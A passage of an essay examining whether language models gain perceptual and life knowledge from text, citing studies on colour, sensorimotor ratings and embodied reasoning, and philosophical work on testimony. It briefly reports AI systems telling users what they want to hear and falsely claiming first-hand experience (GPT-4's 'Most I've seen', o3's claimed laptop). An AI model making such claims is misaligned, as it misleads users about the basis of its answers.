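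The blind participants' knowledge of animal size was less detailed than that of the sighted participants. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows.

These results show that a person can know a good deal about appearance without seeing anything, and that much of this knowledge comes from inference. They don't show that text alone is enough, because blind adults can touch and hear, and have spent their lives among people who talk to them.

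In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to blind adults, sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4, asking them to guess how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The average correlation with the guesses of a second sighted group was 0.72 for sighted participants and 0.59 for blind participants. GPT-4's guesses had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of either blind or sighted people. Both the people and GPT-4 guessed more colours for objects that benefit from having them, such as a fairy tale book, than for objects like an instruction manual.

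The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as those two books. When Hauptman and colleagues looked only at the difference within each pair, GPT-4 agreed fairly well with blind people (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people (0.23). At least on this measure, it was closer to the blind participants, who had learned about colour through language. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-4 had reasoned about what the colours were for, as blind participants did in their explanations, or had relied on its enormous memory for text.

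### How well models predict human senses

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models how similar pairs of sensations are, such as two colours or two musical notes. The answers correlated with people's judgements in all six datasets. When the colours were mapped so that those rated similar were close together, they formed the colour wheel, where violet lies near red although their wavelengths are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. The ratings therefore reflected how colours look to people, not just the physics of light. Marjieh and colleagues treat the results as a lower bound on how much can be learned about perception from language, since a better model might extract more.

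*Language captures rich information about perceptibility* reports similar success when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged whether someone could see or hear a thing from across the street or a block away. The models' answers correlated highly with those of blind and sighted people, though both underestimated what people can perceive.

Models have done worse on questions about how people experience a concept through the senses and movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,400 words by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini with people's ratings. The questions included how exciting a flower is, how much people experience it by smelling, and how much they experience it by moving the torso. The test was whether each model's ratings were as close to an individual person's as other people's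 ratings were. The models passed in 16 of 28 comparisons on questions that did not ask about the senses or movement, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six passes on the senses and movement.

The models that were also trained on images matched people better on visual questions. The image training may have caused this, but the models differed in other ways too. All four are several generations old.

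A newer study suggests that the gap isn't simply due to the lack of a body. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) compared the distances between words in GPT-4o-mini's ratings with those in people's ratings. The correlation was 0.19, and it rose to 0.72 after they trained the model on people's ratings of other words. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model also improved on questions about movement.

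The training gave the model only more records of what people said about their sensations. The model may have learned something new about the senses, or it may have already had the information and learned how to use it in ratings. Either way, a low score before this training is weak evidence that text lacks the information. The benefit depended on the form of the task, since training in a question-and-answer format helped much less with ratings.

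Training on images also helps models less than one might expect. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models on questions that people can answer by imagining a scene, such as whether someone's elbows are above or below their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. People got 86% right, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69%. In four direct comparisons, models trained on images beat the text-only models they were built from by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. If lack of sight were the main problem, training on images should have helped more. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so these scores may be a poor guide to current models.

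Some of the good results could also be misleading, because a large model's training data may include published human ratings and descriptions of the colour wheel. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) used simple word vectors instead of large language models partly to avoid this problem.

All these studies measure how well a model predicts what people say about their senses. Even a model with a perfect score could be like Mary before she left the room, when she knew the facts about color but had never seen it.

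### Taking someone else's word

The colleague concludes that a model's views on such matters are second-hand or unjustified. Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) argues that people can gain second-hand knowledge from a speaker who lacks that knowledge. In one of its examples, Stella is a teacher whose religious beliefs lead her to reject evolution. She still teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she thinks she has a duty to present what the best evidence supports. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know this, although Stella doesn't believe it. In Lackey's view, second-hand knowledge depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable.

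If she is right, a chatbot could pass on knowledge about childbirth without having given birth, and even without having beliefs, as long as it had good sources and reported them accurately. Stella wants to report her sources accurately, but a chatbot may have learned in training to tell people what they want to hear.

Other philosophers, such as Richard Moran, think that a person who tells someone something also takes responsibility for its truth. A chatbot arguably can't do this, in which case relying on one would be more like reading a thermometer than taking a friend's word. People can also learn from a thermometer if they have reason to think it works, so the question is again whether the source is reliable.

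Some information is lost when a chatbot learns about life from people's accounts of it. A widow can say how long ago her husband died and whether she expected it. A chatbot may draw on thousands of such accounts, and the reader usually can't tell whose. People who write about grief may also differ from those who don't, just as published engineering reports may leave out rejected designs. But the widow may have been through only one such loss, so thousands of accounts are better evidence than hers of how long bereaved people usually have trouble sleeping.

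Moral questions are harder, because a correct answer may not be all that people want. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people should aim to understand why an action is right or wrong. This means being able to explain the reasons and apply them to similar cases. Someone who gives up meat only because a trusted friend says eating it is wrong may know that it is wrong, but doesn't understand why. Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) replies that relying on moral advice is not wrong in principle. People often have good reason to seek it, for example when they suspect that self-interest is affecting their judgement.

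Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to tell his dying mother that her house has burned down. If he simply does what it recommends, Hills would say that he lacks understanding, but she would say the same if he had obeyed a wise grandmother. She objects to how he uses the advice, whether or not the adviser has life experience. For Sliwa, the important question is whether he has good reason to trust the adviser. The grandmother has an advantage if he has seen her handle such situations well, since a chatbot rarely has a comparable record with him.

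Whether the chatbot itself understands is a separate question. Researchers could test this using the abilities that Hills lists. They could change the case so that the mother has asked about the house, or could still recover, and see whether the chatbot changes its advice and reasons sensibly.

### What an explanation of the process adds

Process evidence can help show whether a model retrieved its advice or worked it out. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that models can have *tacit knowledge* of a rule, meaning an internal structure that causes the behaviour the rule describes. Budding's main example comes from Meng and colleagues, who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. This is unlikely to have been in its training data, so the model probably combined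 the altered fact with others about Berlin.

Researchers could study personal advice in the same way. If a model tells a new father that the sleepless nights will probably ease after a few months, it may have repeated a common sentence from parenting websites, or it may have combined what he wrote about his daughter's feeding with general facts about babies. The advice would fit his situation better in the second case, even though the general facts came from other parents.

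Knowing how a model works can also expose a false claim to experience. When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 why it had chosen a certain number of colours for an instruction manual, it began, "Most I've seen". A sighted participant also cited "my experience" of manuals. The person had presumably seen some, but a text-only model could not have. As with the laptop that o3 claimed to use, knowing what equipment the model had is enough to show that the claim is false. The claim therefore gives the reader a bad reason to trust the number. Examining the model's activations might reveal where the number came from.

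Some claims of this kind are true in a limited sense. A coding agent that writes "in my experience, this test fails on Windows" may have run the test four times that afternoon. Those runs would appear in the logs and would count as experience by Sutton's definition.

Explaining how a model reached a conclusion cannot show that data is worse evidence than experience. Researchers may be able to trace an answer back to other people's reports. To decide whether those reports are worse evidence than a person's own memories, they would have to compare how often each leads to the truth, and the result will probably depend on the question.

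People's accounts of what their lives have taught them need checking too. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could not say what had influenced a choice they had made moments earlier, and a lesson from thirty years of work is harder to trace. The older colleague may say experience taught him that light decks sway too much, but he may have read it as a student or be remembering one alarming afternoon on one bridge. Unlike the model, he has felt decks move, but he may still have drawn the wrong lesson. The town could ask both him and the model to predict how many pedestrians will complain about each of its next ten footbridges, and then count the complaints.
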